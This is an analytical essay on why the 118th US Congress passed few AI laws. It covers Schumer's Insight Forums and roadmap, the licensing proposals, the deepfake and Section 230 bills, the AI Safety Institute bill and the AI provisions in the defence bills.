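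A short measure could have passed faster as part of the defence bill, which Congress completed in December of both years. Sponsors used this route for AI in 2023. Law360 reported that Schumer had added several AI proposals to the Senate's version, including one that would make financial regulators report on how the industry they regulate uses AI. That proposal, like Hammond's examples from the same bill, assigned work to federal agencies and put no duty on AI developers.

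### Schumer's plan, from weeks to months

Schumer announced his AI effort on 13 April 2023, a month before Altman's hearing. According to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, his framework would require companies to let independent experts test AI systems before each release or update, and to give users the results. This was a binding frontier duty, except that he did not limit it to frontier models. He planned to refine the proposal "in the coming weeks" and to develop a comprehensive bill with Senate committees.

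The next version came ten weeks later, on 21 June, in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Schumer called it the SAFE Innovation framework, after four aims in the transcript from CSIS (2023):

- **Security** meant keeping dangerous uses of AI from foreign adversaries and criminals, and protecting workers from losing their jobs.
- **Accountability** covered harms such as biased hiring, the exploitation of children and the use of artists' work without credit.
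- **Foundations** referred to democracy, and above all to elections.
- **Explainability** meant that users should be able to learn why a system gave a particular answer.

Innovation was to be the "North Star" above all four. Schumer left the April requirement for independent testing out of the speech. The most specific duty he proposed instead was for companies to build systems that could explain their answers in simple terms, though he conceded that even experts often could not say why an algorithm produced a given result. Companies could have complied with the testing rule much more easily, and seven of them promised the White House a voluntary form of outside testing the month after the speech.

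Schumer also said that ordinary hearings, in which each senator asks questions for five minutes, were too slow for AI. Instead, he planned to hold "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn, where experts would do "years of work in a matter of months". When his host asked how long a law would take, he declined to set a deadline but said it would be months, not days, weeks or years.

Jake Denton, a technology researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, told Fox News that the targets kept changing and that nobody ever saw the text of a bill. Fortune (2023) described the House's AI legislation as scattershot and reported that Republican leaders there had set no ambitious goals.

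By July, Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* had forecast that a comprehensive AI bill was unlikely to move before 2024. The forecast followed from Schumer's plan, since the nine forums would not begin until September and he wanted committee chairs to draw on them when they wrote their bills. Washington Examiner's *Senate stalls on artificial intelligence legislation while Schumer organizes 'forums'* drew the same conclusion and warned that the forums could hold up major legislation.

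### The nine forums

The first forum, with the technology executives, took place on 13 September. The second came on 24 October, after the shutdown dispute and most of the House's weeks without a Speaker. Schumer and his three co-hosts, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, then held seven more in six weeks. All nine were closed to the public and the press. Lazzaro counted 165 guests in total.

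The two forums on 6 December covered "doomsday scenarios" and national security, the subjects closest to the concerns of AI safety advocates. Miller (2023) describes both in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. The first had seventeen guests, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and senior staff from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Schumer opened by giving each guest up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe. Several said zero, and Russell told Miller that almost all of those who did had money at stake in the industry.

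Besides the four hosts, only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, attended any part of that session. More than 60 had attended the September forum with the executives. Some of the difference must be due to the executives' celebrity and to fatigue after seven earlier forums, and other senators may have sent staff. But the low attendance would have given little encouragement to an advocate counting likely votes for a law on extreme risks.

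The series ended nearly eight months after Schumer's announcement. According to Miller, Rounds then told reporters that the committees should say which parts of the subject they wanted to take up. Schumer told the final session that comprehensive legislation was "exceedingly ambitious". He had used the same words in June, so this was not a retreat.

### The May 2024 roadmap

Schumer's group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a 31-page "roadmap". Its largest recommendation was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development. According to Roll Call (2024), the senators took the figure from the 2021 report of a commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Schmidt was also a guest at two of the forums.

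The roadmap was much less definite about rules for companies. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the roadmap proposed no specific legislation. The roadmap suggested that committees consider banning some uses of AI, such as social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour), and work on privacy, transparency and the protection of children. IAPP found few calls for explicit guardrails. Of the three sizes of statute compared here, only single-issue laws had a clear place in the roadmap. Schumer had wanted to require independent testing in April 2023, but by the time of the roadmap it was at most a subject for committees to examine.

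Schumer presented the document to the Senate as a starting point for committee chairs. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he said, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. He hoped to pass laws by the end of the year and promised not to make bills that were ready wait for the others. He also said he planned to meet soon with Johnson, who had been Speaker for almost seven months, to make the effort "bicameral", since any AI statute would also have to pass the House.

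The roadmap came 398 days after the April announcement. That left only 233 days in the Congress, including the August recess and the campaign. The day after the roadmap's release, Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024) concluded that a comprehensive law was still unlikely in that Congress.

### Whether the forums cost Congress a law

Critics object to how long the forums took and to what they produced. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, attended the first one and told Axios in December that it was disappointing to have so little beyond conversation. The Catholic magazine Commonweal complained that Schumer's group had offered research money when the public needed rules, and claimed that it wrote its roadmap without meaningful input from labour representatives or civil liberties advocates. But according to Miller's guest lists, thirteen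 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums came from unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union took part in the ninth. These guests may still have had little influence on the roadmap, and that may be what Commonweal meant.

Schumer's defenders can point to how little senators knew about AI. Wasil had found that congressional staff wanted someone to explain the basics, and senators could ask naive questions in private. Mike Capps, an AI executive who attended the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the senators were well informed and that about 80 staff members were taking notes. Young said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government. Schumer later counted more than 70 senators who had attended at least one forum. Any contested bill needed at least nine Republican votes, so he had good reason to recruit Republican partners before writing one.

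There was also a practical argument for starting outside the committees, since AI falls under many of them. The working group said it wanted to complement their work for that reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bipartisan Senate group proposes $32B in annual federal funding for AI innovation* (2024). But the forums did not settle which committees would write which bills. When the forums ended, Axios still expected disputes over jurisdiction, and a lobbyist wondered whether committees could produce serious text in the "truncated 2024 calendar".

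The agreement Young noticed was also easier to reach because the senators had no bill to consider. Senators who agree that government should protect workers or prevent disasters may still disagree about which agency should do it, what a company must disclose and who can sue. Those questions had divided the supporters of privacy legislation. MacCleery said disagreement among the major AI companies had been "paralyzing" for Congress, and with a draft, the companies would have had to say which clauses they opposed. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who admired Schumer's approach, had told Axios in July that companies should support specific legislative texts in the coming months.

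The charge that Schumer bypassed the committees is only partly fair. In June 2023 he asked their chairs to begin work with their Republican counterparts (Stars and Stripes, 2023), and he never told them to stop. But the chairs knew that he would decide which bills reached the floor, and that he was organising months of meetings to find out what those bills should contain. It therefore made sense for anyone without a strong view to wait, and Rounds's remark in December suggests that many did.

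How much the delay mattered depends on the scope of the law. For a licensing statute, the forums probably made no difference. In *Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress* (September 2023), Grisales reported that McCarthy opposed a new agency to regulate AI, a central idea in the Senate's discussions.

The forums delayed a frontier-duties statute more. If Schumer had turned his April testing requirement into a bill by June and sent it to a committee, the Senate might have debated it that autumn. The bill would still have had to wait for the House, which was unable or unlikely to act until the spring of 2024. The forums therefore delayed such a bill by perhaps six months in the Senate but less in the House. The extra months would have been useful for negotiation, and a Senate vote would have shown which Republicans were willing to support binding rules, but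 the bill would still have needed House leaders' consent.

Waiting was least useful for single-issue bills, since senators can judge a ban on fake sexual images or fraudulent campaign videos without studying machine learning. In his June 2023 speech, Schumer gave the coming election as a reason to move quickly. The Senate Rules Committee voted on three election bills on the day he presented the roadmap, less than six months before polling day. His promise that day not to delay finished bills while others were unfinished would have been more useful a year earlier.

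In June, Schumer cited the large laws Congress had passed in 2021 and 2022 as proof that his method could work. But Democrats controlled the House in those years, so a bipartisan group of senators that reached agreement could count on a friendly Speaker. In 2023 Schumer formed the same kind of group but had no comparable partner in the House.

### Whether election years prevent legislation

Schumer's timetable put the drafting of bills into 2024, a presidential election year. The 118th Congress produced most of its laws in its second session, which covered that year. The National Archives list 34 laws from the first session, which leaves 240 of the 274 for the second. These figures are evidence against the common claim that Congress cannot legislate in presidential election years because members are away campaigning and neither party wants to give the other a success.

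Other recent Congresses with divided control followed a similar pattern. The trade association ASA's *The First Session of the Do Nothing 118th Congress* (2024) gives 70 to 73 laws for the first years of the Congresses elected in 2010 and 2012. The Daily Signal's *Turns Out the 113th Congress Wasn't the 'Least Productive'* repeats the Pew Research Center's counts for their lame-duck sessions. The middle column is calculated by subtraction. The 2024 figures are approximate because they use Roll Call's late-October count of 106 laws as the dividing line.

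| Congress | First year | Election year before the lame duck | Lame duck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 70–73 | 123–126 | 87 | 283 |
| 2013–14 | 70–73 | 112–115 | 111 | 296 |
| 2023–24 | 34 | 72 | 168 | 274 |

All three Congresses enacted more laws in the election year, even without counting the lame-duck session, probably because unfinished bills die with the Congress and so sponsors and leaders finish what they can. The totals show that any harm campaigns do to ordinary bills is smaller than the effect of the deadline, but they do not show that campaigns help legislation.

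Many of those bills had no opponents. Pew Research Center's *Nothing lame about this lame duck* classified 32% of the laws from 2019 and 2020 as ceremonial, such as those that name post offices or authorise commemorative coins. Even the other 68% included corrections of typing errors in earlier laws. The passage of either kind is weak evidence that Congress could pass a bill that powerful companies might resist.

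The four binding technology laws compared earlier are a better test. Two of them, FOSTA and the TikTok law, became law in April of an election year, and the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act about three months before the 2024 election. So an election year did not prevent Congress from regulating technology companies, at least before the summer recess.

The campaign took away working days. When the Congress had enacted 78 laws, News From The States reported that members planned to spend only 35 more days in Washington that year. The election break alone lasted 47 days, from late September to 12 November. A bill that had cleared its committees by April could have avoided most of this lost time, but Schumer's group did not publish its roadmap until mid-May.

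### The lame-duck session

Congress has held a lame-duck session after every federal election since 2000. These sessions once produced about a fifth of a Congress's laws, but their share has grown. In early 2021, Pew found that 44% of the 116th Congress's laws had come from its lame-duck session, the highest share since Pew's data began in 1973. By the rough count above, the share for the 118th Congress was 61%.

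Congress has passed some major regulatory laws in lame-duck sessions. The Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* lists the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which set deadlines for cutting pollution from new cars; the 1980 "Superfund" law on cleaning up chemical contamination; and the 2010 food safety law. A defeated or divided Congress can therefore put new duties on industry in its last weeks.

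The House had passed a version of all three bills before the election, so members returned to finish negotiating them. No bill to license AI or impose duties on frontier AI had passed either chamber by November 2024.

The parties' incentives were different too. In 1980 and 2010, Democrats still held both chambers and the presidency but were about to lose some of that power, so they had good reason to finish their bills. In 1970, the election left a Democratic Congress and a Republican president in place, so neither side could expect much better terms in January. In November 2024, Republicans could block an AI bill in the House and write their own once they controlled both chambers and the presidency in January.

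The 2024 lame-duck session lasted 53 days, but the House met on only 28 of them and the Senate on 29. Its main business was to keep the government open. On 17 December, leaders of both parties announced a spending agreement that included the Take It Down Act, a deepfake ban. President-elect Trump objected because he wanted the agreement to deal with the debt limit. The House rejected a replacement by 174 to 235 on 19 December and passed a smaller one the next day without the deepfake ban. The annual defence bill passed the same month, by 281 to 140 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate. Its negotiators had released their final text on 7 December, so any AI measure had to be in the text by then to become law through that bill.

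## What happened to the AI bills of 2023 and 2024

The proposals that would have put the heaviest duties on AI developers made the least progress in the 118th Congress. Two groups of senators outlined licensing systems, but only one introduced a bill, in the last weeks of the Congress. A Senate committee approved a bill with lighter duties, and the full Senate passed two bills on sexual deepfakes. The table lists the proposals from largest to smallest, with the AI Safety Institute bill last because it would not have bound any company.

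| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main effect on private parties | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework, September 2023 | Blumenthal, Hawley | Licences for developers of advanced models | Never introduced as a bill |
| Extreme-risk framework, April 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Licences to release the most powerful models | Related bill introduced in December 2024, too late for committee action |
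| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Thune, Klobuchar | Risk assessments and self-certification | Approved in committee, no Senate vote |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Exposure to lawsuits over generative AI | Cruz objected on the Senate floor |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Klobuchar, Hawley | Ban on deceptive AI media about federal candidates | Approved in committee, no Senate vote |
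| DEFIANCE Act | Durbin, Graham | Victims could sue over sexual deepfakes | Passed the Senate, no House vote |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell, Young | None | Approved in committee, left out of must-pass bills |

### Two licensing frameworks and one late bill

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that heard Altman ask for licensing. On 8 September 2023, less than four months later, they published a framework for a law. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have needed a licence from an independent oversight body, according to AGORA's copy of the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The senators also wanted developers to face more liability for harm and to disclose more about their systems.

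Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. The following June, Axios' *AI regulation hits a wall in the House* (2024) reported that the two senators were talking to IBM, which opposed licensing, and that Blumenthal expected to introduce a bill within a couple of months. The Congress ended without that bill.

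The two senators most publicly committed to licensing did not produce a bill in the sixteen months after their framework, although they had professional staff and a subcommittee of their own. There was therefore no bill for a committee chair to refuse a hearing or for another senator to object to. Wasil regretted arriving in Washington without a draft in the spring of 2023. A draft from an advocate might have saved the two senators some work, but it would not have settled what to concede to IBM or given them a reason to expect a vote in the House.

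Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led the other group, with the Democrat Jack Reed, the Republican Jerry Moran and the independent Angus King. Their April 2024 framework dealt only with the extreme risk of AI helping with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a very large amount for the time, and developers would have needed a licence to release one. The group introduced a related bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, in December 2024, weeks before Romney retired and the Congress ended. As of February 2025, the bill was not scheduled for reintroduction, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025).

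Hawley, Romney and Moran publicly supported some form of licensing, accounting for three of the nine Republican votes needed to end a filibuster. Other Republicans may have been willing to join them, but without a bill, none had to take a public position.

### The Thune-Klobuchar bill

John Thune, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, introduced the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act with Klobuchar on 15 November 2023. Under the bill, the government's standards institute, NIST, would have done research to support standards for testing and risk assessment. Companies would then have certified their own compliance, with limited enforcement by the Commerce Department. The bill's requirements were similar in weight to those of a frontier-duties statute, but the main ones applied to AI in sensitive uses, such as running critical infrastructure, and not to models above some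 threshold of computation.

The bill's prospects looked better than those of licensing. In autumn 2023, the R Street Institute listed it among the measures that might be achievable, but thought Congress should study licensing and consider it only as a last resort. The Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, according to LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB3312*. The bill, which would have placed some enforceable duties on AI companies, thus had a sponsor in the Republican leadership and the approval of a committee chaired by a Democrat.

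That approval had also taken more than eight months. The committee had to reschedule its AI markup several times and finally met just before the Senate's August recess. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) judged the chance of passage that year very slim, though Schumer had talked of using September and December. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, said he would oppose the AI bills unless the sponsors changed them before they reached the floor, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024). His opposition ruled out quick passage by unanimous consent. Passing the bill would instead have taken days of floor time, and Schumer never set aside that time for a bill that the House had shown no sign of taking up.

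### The bill to remove Section 230 immunity

Hawley and Blumenthal did introduce a smaller bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post, but courts had not settled whether it also protects a company whose chatbot writes the harmful text itself. The bill would have removed the protection from claims involving generative AI. It would have created no new duty of care, but it would have let injured people enforce existing ones without first having to defeat an immunity defence.

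They introduced the bill on 14 June 2023, and it went to the Commerce Committee. ProPublica's *S.1993*, a copy of the bill's record from May 2024, lists no further committee action. On 13 December 2023, Hawley tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Cruz objected, which blocked the request. The Office of Josh Hawley's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023) gives the senator's account of the request. Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) and Tech Policy Press both identify Cruz as the objector.

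No other senator had to take a position on the bill, but some coverage made the outcome sound like a defeat in a vote. Cohen (2023), in *Senate Rejects Bill Stripping Section 230 Protections for AI in Landmark Vote*, reported that "the Senate shot down" the bill. Cruz's complaint that the Senate had not debated the bill was accurate, since no committee had marked it up. Two days earlier, a coalition that included the R Street Institute (2023) had written to the party leaders that the bill was sweeping and would threaten free expression and innovation.

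Senators often make such requests to put opponents on record, and Hawley may not have expected to succeed. On the same day, the Democrat Ed Markey asked for unanimous consent to pass a ban on sharing files for 3D-printed guns online, a request that was certain to meet an objection and did (Congressional Record, 2023). The episode is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for Hawley's bill after a proper debate. It shows that a Republican sponsor could not count on his own party to let an AI bill through, even one meant to expose large technology companies to lawsuits.

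### Election deepfakes and the DEFIANCE Act

The election bills had their own deadline, the 2024 election. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of candidates for federal office. The REAL Political Ads Act would have required campaign advertisements to carry a disclosure if they contained AI-generated images or video. Klobuchar, a lead sponsor of both, chaired the Senate Rules Committee, so she was well placed to advance them in committee. In May 2024 her committee approved three election bills, including the ban and a disclosure requirement.

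None of the three received a vote in the full Senate. Rules on political advertisements raise free-speech objections that a ban on fake sexual images mostly avoids, because even a satirical or misleading video of a politician is political speech. The parties also disagreed about urgency. In June, Democrats and some Senate Republicans wanted to act before the election, but an adviser who supported Donald Trump's campaign told Axios that House Republicans preferred "watchful waiting". After the election, the sponsors no longer had their best argument for acting that year.

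The DEFIANCE Act went furthest. It would have let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves made or shared without their consent. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, sponsored it in the Senate, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez led it in the House. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in July 2024, which means no senator, including Cruz, objected.

The House never voted on the DEFIANCE Act. In December, Ocasio-Cortez said House Republican leaders were committed to moving the bill, according to Axios, and that a Republican co-sponsor could reintroduce it the following year. That same month the Senate passed the Take It Down Act, which also addressed nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, but the session ended before the House voted on it. Bills of this scope could pass the Senate in 2024, and the House was the remaining obstacle.

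### What House Republican leaders would accept

Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, set up a bipartisan task force on AI on 20 February 2024. Jeffries wanted Congress to keep America in the lead while "preventing bad actors from exploiting this evolving technology", according to the joint announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024). The chair, California Republican Jay Obernolte, promised a report on the regulatory standards and congressional action needed. His Democratic counterpart was Ted Lieu, also from California. The 24 members would write recommendations but no legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*.

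In June, before the task force had reported, majority leader Steve Scalise met its Republican members and several committee chairs. Someone in the room told Axios that House Republicans would not support bills that did any of the following:

- set up agencies
- established licensing requirements
- spent money on research and development
- "unleashed" trial lawyers on developers
- favoured one technology over another
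- created burdens on new developers

The list comes from an unnamed person, but the participants' public statements support much of it. Scalise told Fox News that there was no consensus on AI legislation, and he opposed new regulations "to solve a problem that doesn't exist". Obernolte said Scalise had made his position clear on "universal licensing requirements" and new federal agencies. French Hill, an Arkansas Republican on the task force, thought a broad European-style law was premature and preferred to look at one sector at a time. Johnson had said in May that too much regulation of AI companies would stifle innovation.

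Lieu replied that he was surprised by "how unfamiliar Majority Leader Scalise is" with the task force's work. He said its members from both parties agreed that Congress should encourage innovation while reducing the technology's potential for harm. But the task force had no part in deciding what reached the floor, and Scalise had a large say in it.

These positions ruled out most of the proposals in the table. Licensing would have required both a licence and a new agency, each of which was ruled out. The Section 230 bill would have brought lawsuits against developers, and the Thune-Klobuchar bill might have counted as a burden on new developers. A narrow rule against a particular use of AI was still possible, especially if an existing agency or prosecutors could enforce it. Scalise acknowledged that there were "gaps in the law" worth examining, and Obernolte hoped to pass a short list of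 what he called easy, basic bills that year.

Senate Republicans who supported AI legislation were closer to Scalise's position than the headlines suggested. Todd Young, one of Schumer's partners in the forums and the roadmap, told Axios that he and Scalise agreed on "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime". He said every bill with a chance in the Senate that year was consistent with this. If Young was right, licensing had also failed in the Senate by the summer of 2024, at least among the Republicans Schumer had recruited.

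The task force delivered its report on 17 December 2024. The Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) describes guiding principles and "forward-looking recommendations", which by then only the next Congress could act on. The Center for AI Policy complained that two years of work had ended in advice to rely on existing laws where possible and keep watching the technology.

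### The AI Safety Institute bill

The Future of AI Innovation Act would have imposed no duties on companies, so it is a useful check on whether such duties stopped the other bills. It would have given a basis in law to the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside NIST that evaluated advanced models and wrote guidelines for testing them. The Biden administration had created the institute under the October 2023 executive order, so a new president could close it. The act's standards would have stayed voluntary, a word that appears in the title of the relevant part, and developers could have ignored them.

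The bill had almost every advantage that the larger proposals lacked. Cantwell, its lead sponsor, chaired the committee that handled it. Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker were among its Republican sponsors, industry supported it, and it authorised no new spending. Young's spokesperson called bills of this kind "base hits". The committee approved it by voice vote on 31 July 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024).

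Cruz fought the bill at that meeting. He said it would give legal standing to a "radical" institute controlled by political appointees and large technology companies, according to MeriTalk. DLA Piper (2024) reported that he tried to remove the institute from the bill and to stop the president from regulating AI without explicit permission from Congress. Another of his amendments would have rescinded Biden's order. It failed 14 to 12 on party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024), so some of the bill's Republican sponsors apparently voted to cancel the order that had created the institute. Axios described what was probably a separate Cruz amendment, which would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI policies. No other senator supported it.

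The Republican Party had promised in its July platform to repeal the order. A Republican senator could like the institute's work and still find the bill awkward to vote for, because it would have preserved part of a policy the party was campaigning against. Cantwell correctly told Cruz that the order was not in the bill, but this did not remove the association between the two.

Young said at the end of the year that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the bill, but Cruz had at least the beginnings of one. He complained that Biden's order had NIST guiding agencies and industry towards standards "by which to regulate AI", and feared that voluntary standards would become the basis for binding ones. Leicht favoured safety institutes for nearly the same reason. Advocates valued such an institute as a step towards regulation, so it could not reassure a senator who wanted to prevent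 regulation.

The House had its own version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which its Science Committee approved in September 2024. The texts differed even on who would set up the body. The House bill assigned this to the under secretary of commerce who runs NIST, while the Senate bill assigned it to "the Director" without saying which one. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) points out that elsewhere in the Senate bill the term meant the head of a different agency, the National Science Foundation. Staff could have resolved such differences quickly if the leaders had agreed to pass a bill.

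Congress did not reach an agreement on AI legislation after the November election. Schumer said on the Senate floor in December that he and Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had then backed out. This is one party's account, but it fits the change in Republicans' incentives, because Cruz was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee and could write his own bill in January. Axios reported that supporters had hoped to add several AI measures to must-pass legislation, but that a few Republicans, including Cruz, prevented it. According to Legilist, the committee did not formally report the institute bill until 18 December, 140 days after approving it. Congress passed the defence bill, the most likely vehicle for AI measures, on the same day.

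The institute proposal imposed no duties on companies, so such duties cannot explain its failure. It failed because of its connection with Biden, a late start, and a small group of determined opponents who only had to wait until January. Any larger AI bill would also have started late and faced determined opponents, and companies would have had more reason to help them. The connection with Biden was more specific to the institute. A rule first proposed by a Republican senator would not have had that connection, and Cruz, who opposed the institute as overreach, was sponsoring the Take It Down Act at the same time.

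### What became law through the defence bills

Since ChatGPT's release, Congress has passed most of its AI legislation as part of the annual defence bill (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The 118th Congress passed two of these bills.

The first cleared the Senate by 87 to 13 on 13 December 2023, the day Cruz blocked Hawley. Schumer told the Senate that it would give the Defense Department more resources to develop and deploy AI. Its provisions included:

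- rewards for people who find flaws in AI models that the department is adopting
- a prize competition for technology that detects or marks AI-generated media
- a study of the weaknesses of military systems that use AI

The second bill passed on 18 December 2024. It directed defence agencies to start pilot programmes and other initiatives to adopt AI, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). It also stated a policy that AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, by the Center for AI Policy, found several provisions useful for AI safety, so the Center's later verdict that "all AI legislative efforts failed" is too sweeping. Mintz was also wrong to call these the first AI provisions of that Congress, since the 2023 act already contained some.

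These provisions gave instructions to government departments and put no general duty on private AI developers. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon may have to meet new conditions as a result, but it accepts them by signing a contract, and a developer with no defence business is unaffected.

The defence bill could have included a more contentious measure. In 2023 its negotiators added an extension of a disputed surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Neither chamber's version had contained the extension, as Senator Mike Lee complained in the Congressional Record. Rand Paul challenged it under a Senate rule against such additions, but the Senate kept it with 65 votes, five more than required. By Lee's account, the controversy also forced House leaders to use the procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. They accepted the higher threshold to keep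 the power from expiring within weeks.

The institute bill needed leaders in both parties who thought it worth a fight that might delay the defence bill, and it did not have them. Neither the lack of a floor vote nor determined opposition was enough by itself to stop it. An AI duty with a real effect on companies would have needed the same commitment from leaders in both parties.

### A count of 150 bills

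*From Proposals to Enactment*, a paper by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, looks beyond these prominent cases. It records the outcomes of 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025. Three passed, none of them on AI safety. Another 89 stalled in committee, 26 saw no action after introduction, 14 expired, 13 reached a calendar of bills awaiting a vote but went no further, and one was voted down or otherwise declined.

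Some of the arithmetic is unreliable. Those outcomes add up to 146, four short of the total. The study also gives an "action rate", defined as

action rate = (bills passed + bills declined) / bills proposed

By the study's own counts, this is 4/150, or 2.7%, but the study reports 4.23% and compares it with 6.25% for all bills. Its collection is also either incomplete or based on a narrow definition of an AI bill, since Hatz and colleagues cite 181 AI bills for 2023 alone. These problems don't change the broad result that few AI bills became law and that they most often stopped in committee.

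A count of bills also misses most of the AI provisions Congress enacted, because they became law as parts of defence acts, not as separate bills. The three bills that passed therefore understate how often Congress legislated on AI, but not how often it imposed binding rules on developers.

The study's most surprising result is that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. Khan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each feature of a bill changes the odds of stalling. Of the twelve features they used, including the subject, the chamber and the sponsor's party, only the number of sponsors stood out, with a coefficient of 0.81 and a p-value of 0.027. That coefficient means the odds of stalling were about 2.2 times as high for each additional unit on whatever scale the model used. Khan and colleagues suggest that a broad coalition brings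 more debate and slows a bill down.

The statistical evidence for this is thin. Anyone who tests twelve features has a good chance of finding one that looks significant by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.004. Khan and colleagues say they applied it, but most of the other printed p-values lie between 0.5 and 0.85, and correction would have raised nearly all of them to 1. So the 0.027 is probably an uncorrected figure that misses the 0.004 threshold.

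Even a solid correlation would not show that having more sponsors makes a bill stall. A bill that sits in committee for a year and a half has more time to collect sponsors than one that moves quickly. Sponsors may also recruit more colleagues to put pressure on a chair who is unwilling to act. And because the study separates bills that stalled in committee from those that saw no action at all, a neglected bill with one sponsor may fall into the second group, which would make having a single sponsor look like an advantage. Bipartisan bills were associated with less stalling, though the coefficient was nowhere near significant.

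Khan and colleagues recommend dedicated AI committees, so that AI bills don't get lost among other business. Such a committee might have marked up the Thune-Klobuchar bill before the summer of 2024. It would not have helped the DEFIANCE Act, which had already passed the Senate, or the institute bill, whose lead sponsor chaired the committee that handled it.

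## Whether a different strategy could have produced a statute

Advocates and sympathetic members of Congress had at least six strategies available in 2023. Each could have changed the outcome only by winning over or getting around someone who could stop a bill. Similar attempts on other subjects give some idea of whether each would have worked, though opponents would have had responses ready.

### A finished bill in the spring

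Wasil wished he had brought a draft bill to Washington in May 2023. If he had, and a Democrat and a Republican in each chamber had introduced it that month, the bill would have reached a committee eleven months before the Center for AI Policy published its text. Its sponsors could have asked for a hearing while public alarm was at its height, and executives who favoured regulation in general would have had a specific proposal to accept or reject.

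Drafting a bill early would have saved time, but a committee chair could still have ignored it. Members did write bipartisan AI bills in 2023. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their Section 230 bill in June. *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* (Turner Lee and Malamud, 2024) lists several others, including an October bill by the Democrat Brian Schatz and the Republican John Kennedy that would have required labels on AI-generated content. Also in June, Lieu, the Republican Ken Buck and others proposed a national commission to recommend how Congress should regulate AI. Neither the labeling bill nor the commission bill became law, although the commission would have imposed no duties on companies.

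Opponents could have resisted a finished bill without criticizing its text by saying that Congress did not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it. Schumer was giving much the same reason for holding his forums. A House chair who disliked the bill could have waited to see what the Senate produced. Finished text would have been more useful to a sponsor who wanted to add it to a bill already moving through Congress.

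### A reporting duty in the defence bill

The annual defence authorization offered the most plausible route, because a provision in it needs no floor time or final vote of its own. A one-page provision could have required any company planning a very large training run to notify the Commerce Department, describe how it would protect the model from theft, and later submit its safety test results. This would have been about the smallest law imposing duties on frontier AI developers that would still matter, since it would have created no agency and companies would not have needed permission to train.

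The Armed Services committees write the defence bill, but other committees have jurisdiction over most duties on commercial AI developers. In the House, a member who wants to offer an amendment on another committee's subject must typically first get a letter from that committee's chair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The letter waives the committee's right to have the bill sent to it. The same requirement applies to text in the draft bill, so a chair can keep a provision out at this stage by declining to sign.

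Chairs who do sign waivers protect their committees' jurisdiction. Maxine Waters, who chaired the Financial Services Committee in 2022, waived its right to consider that year's defence bill but reserved its claim to the subject in future. Her letter, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), also asked that her members be given seats in any conference with the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 some incoming House committee chairs were still protecting their jurisdiction by lobbying against a special AI panel.

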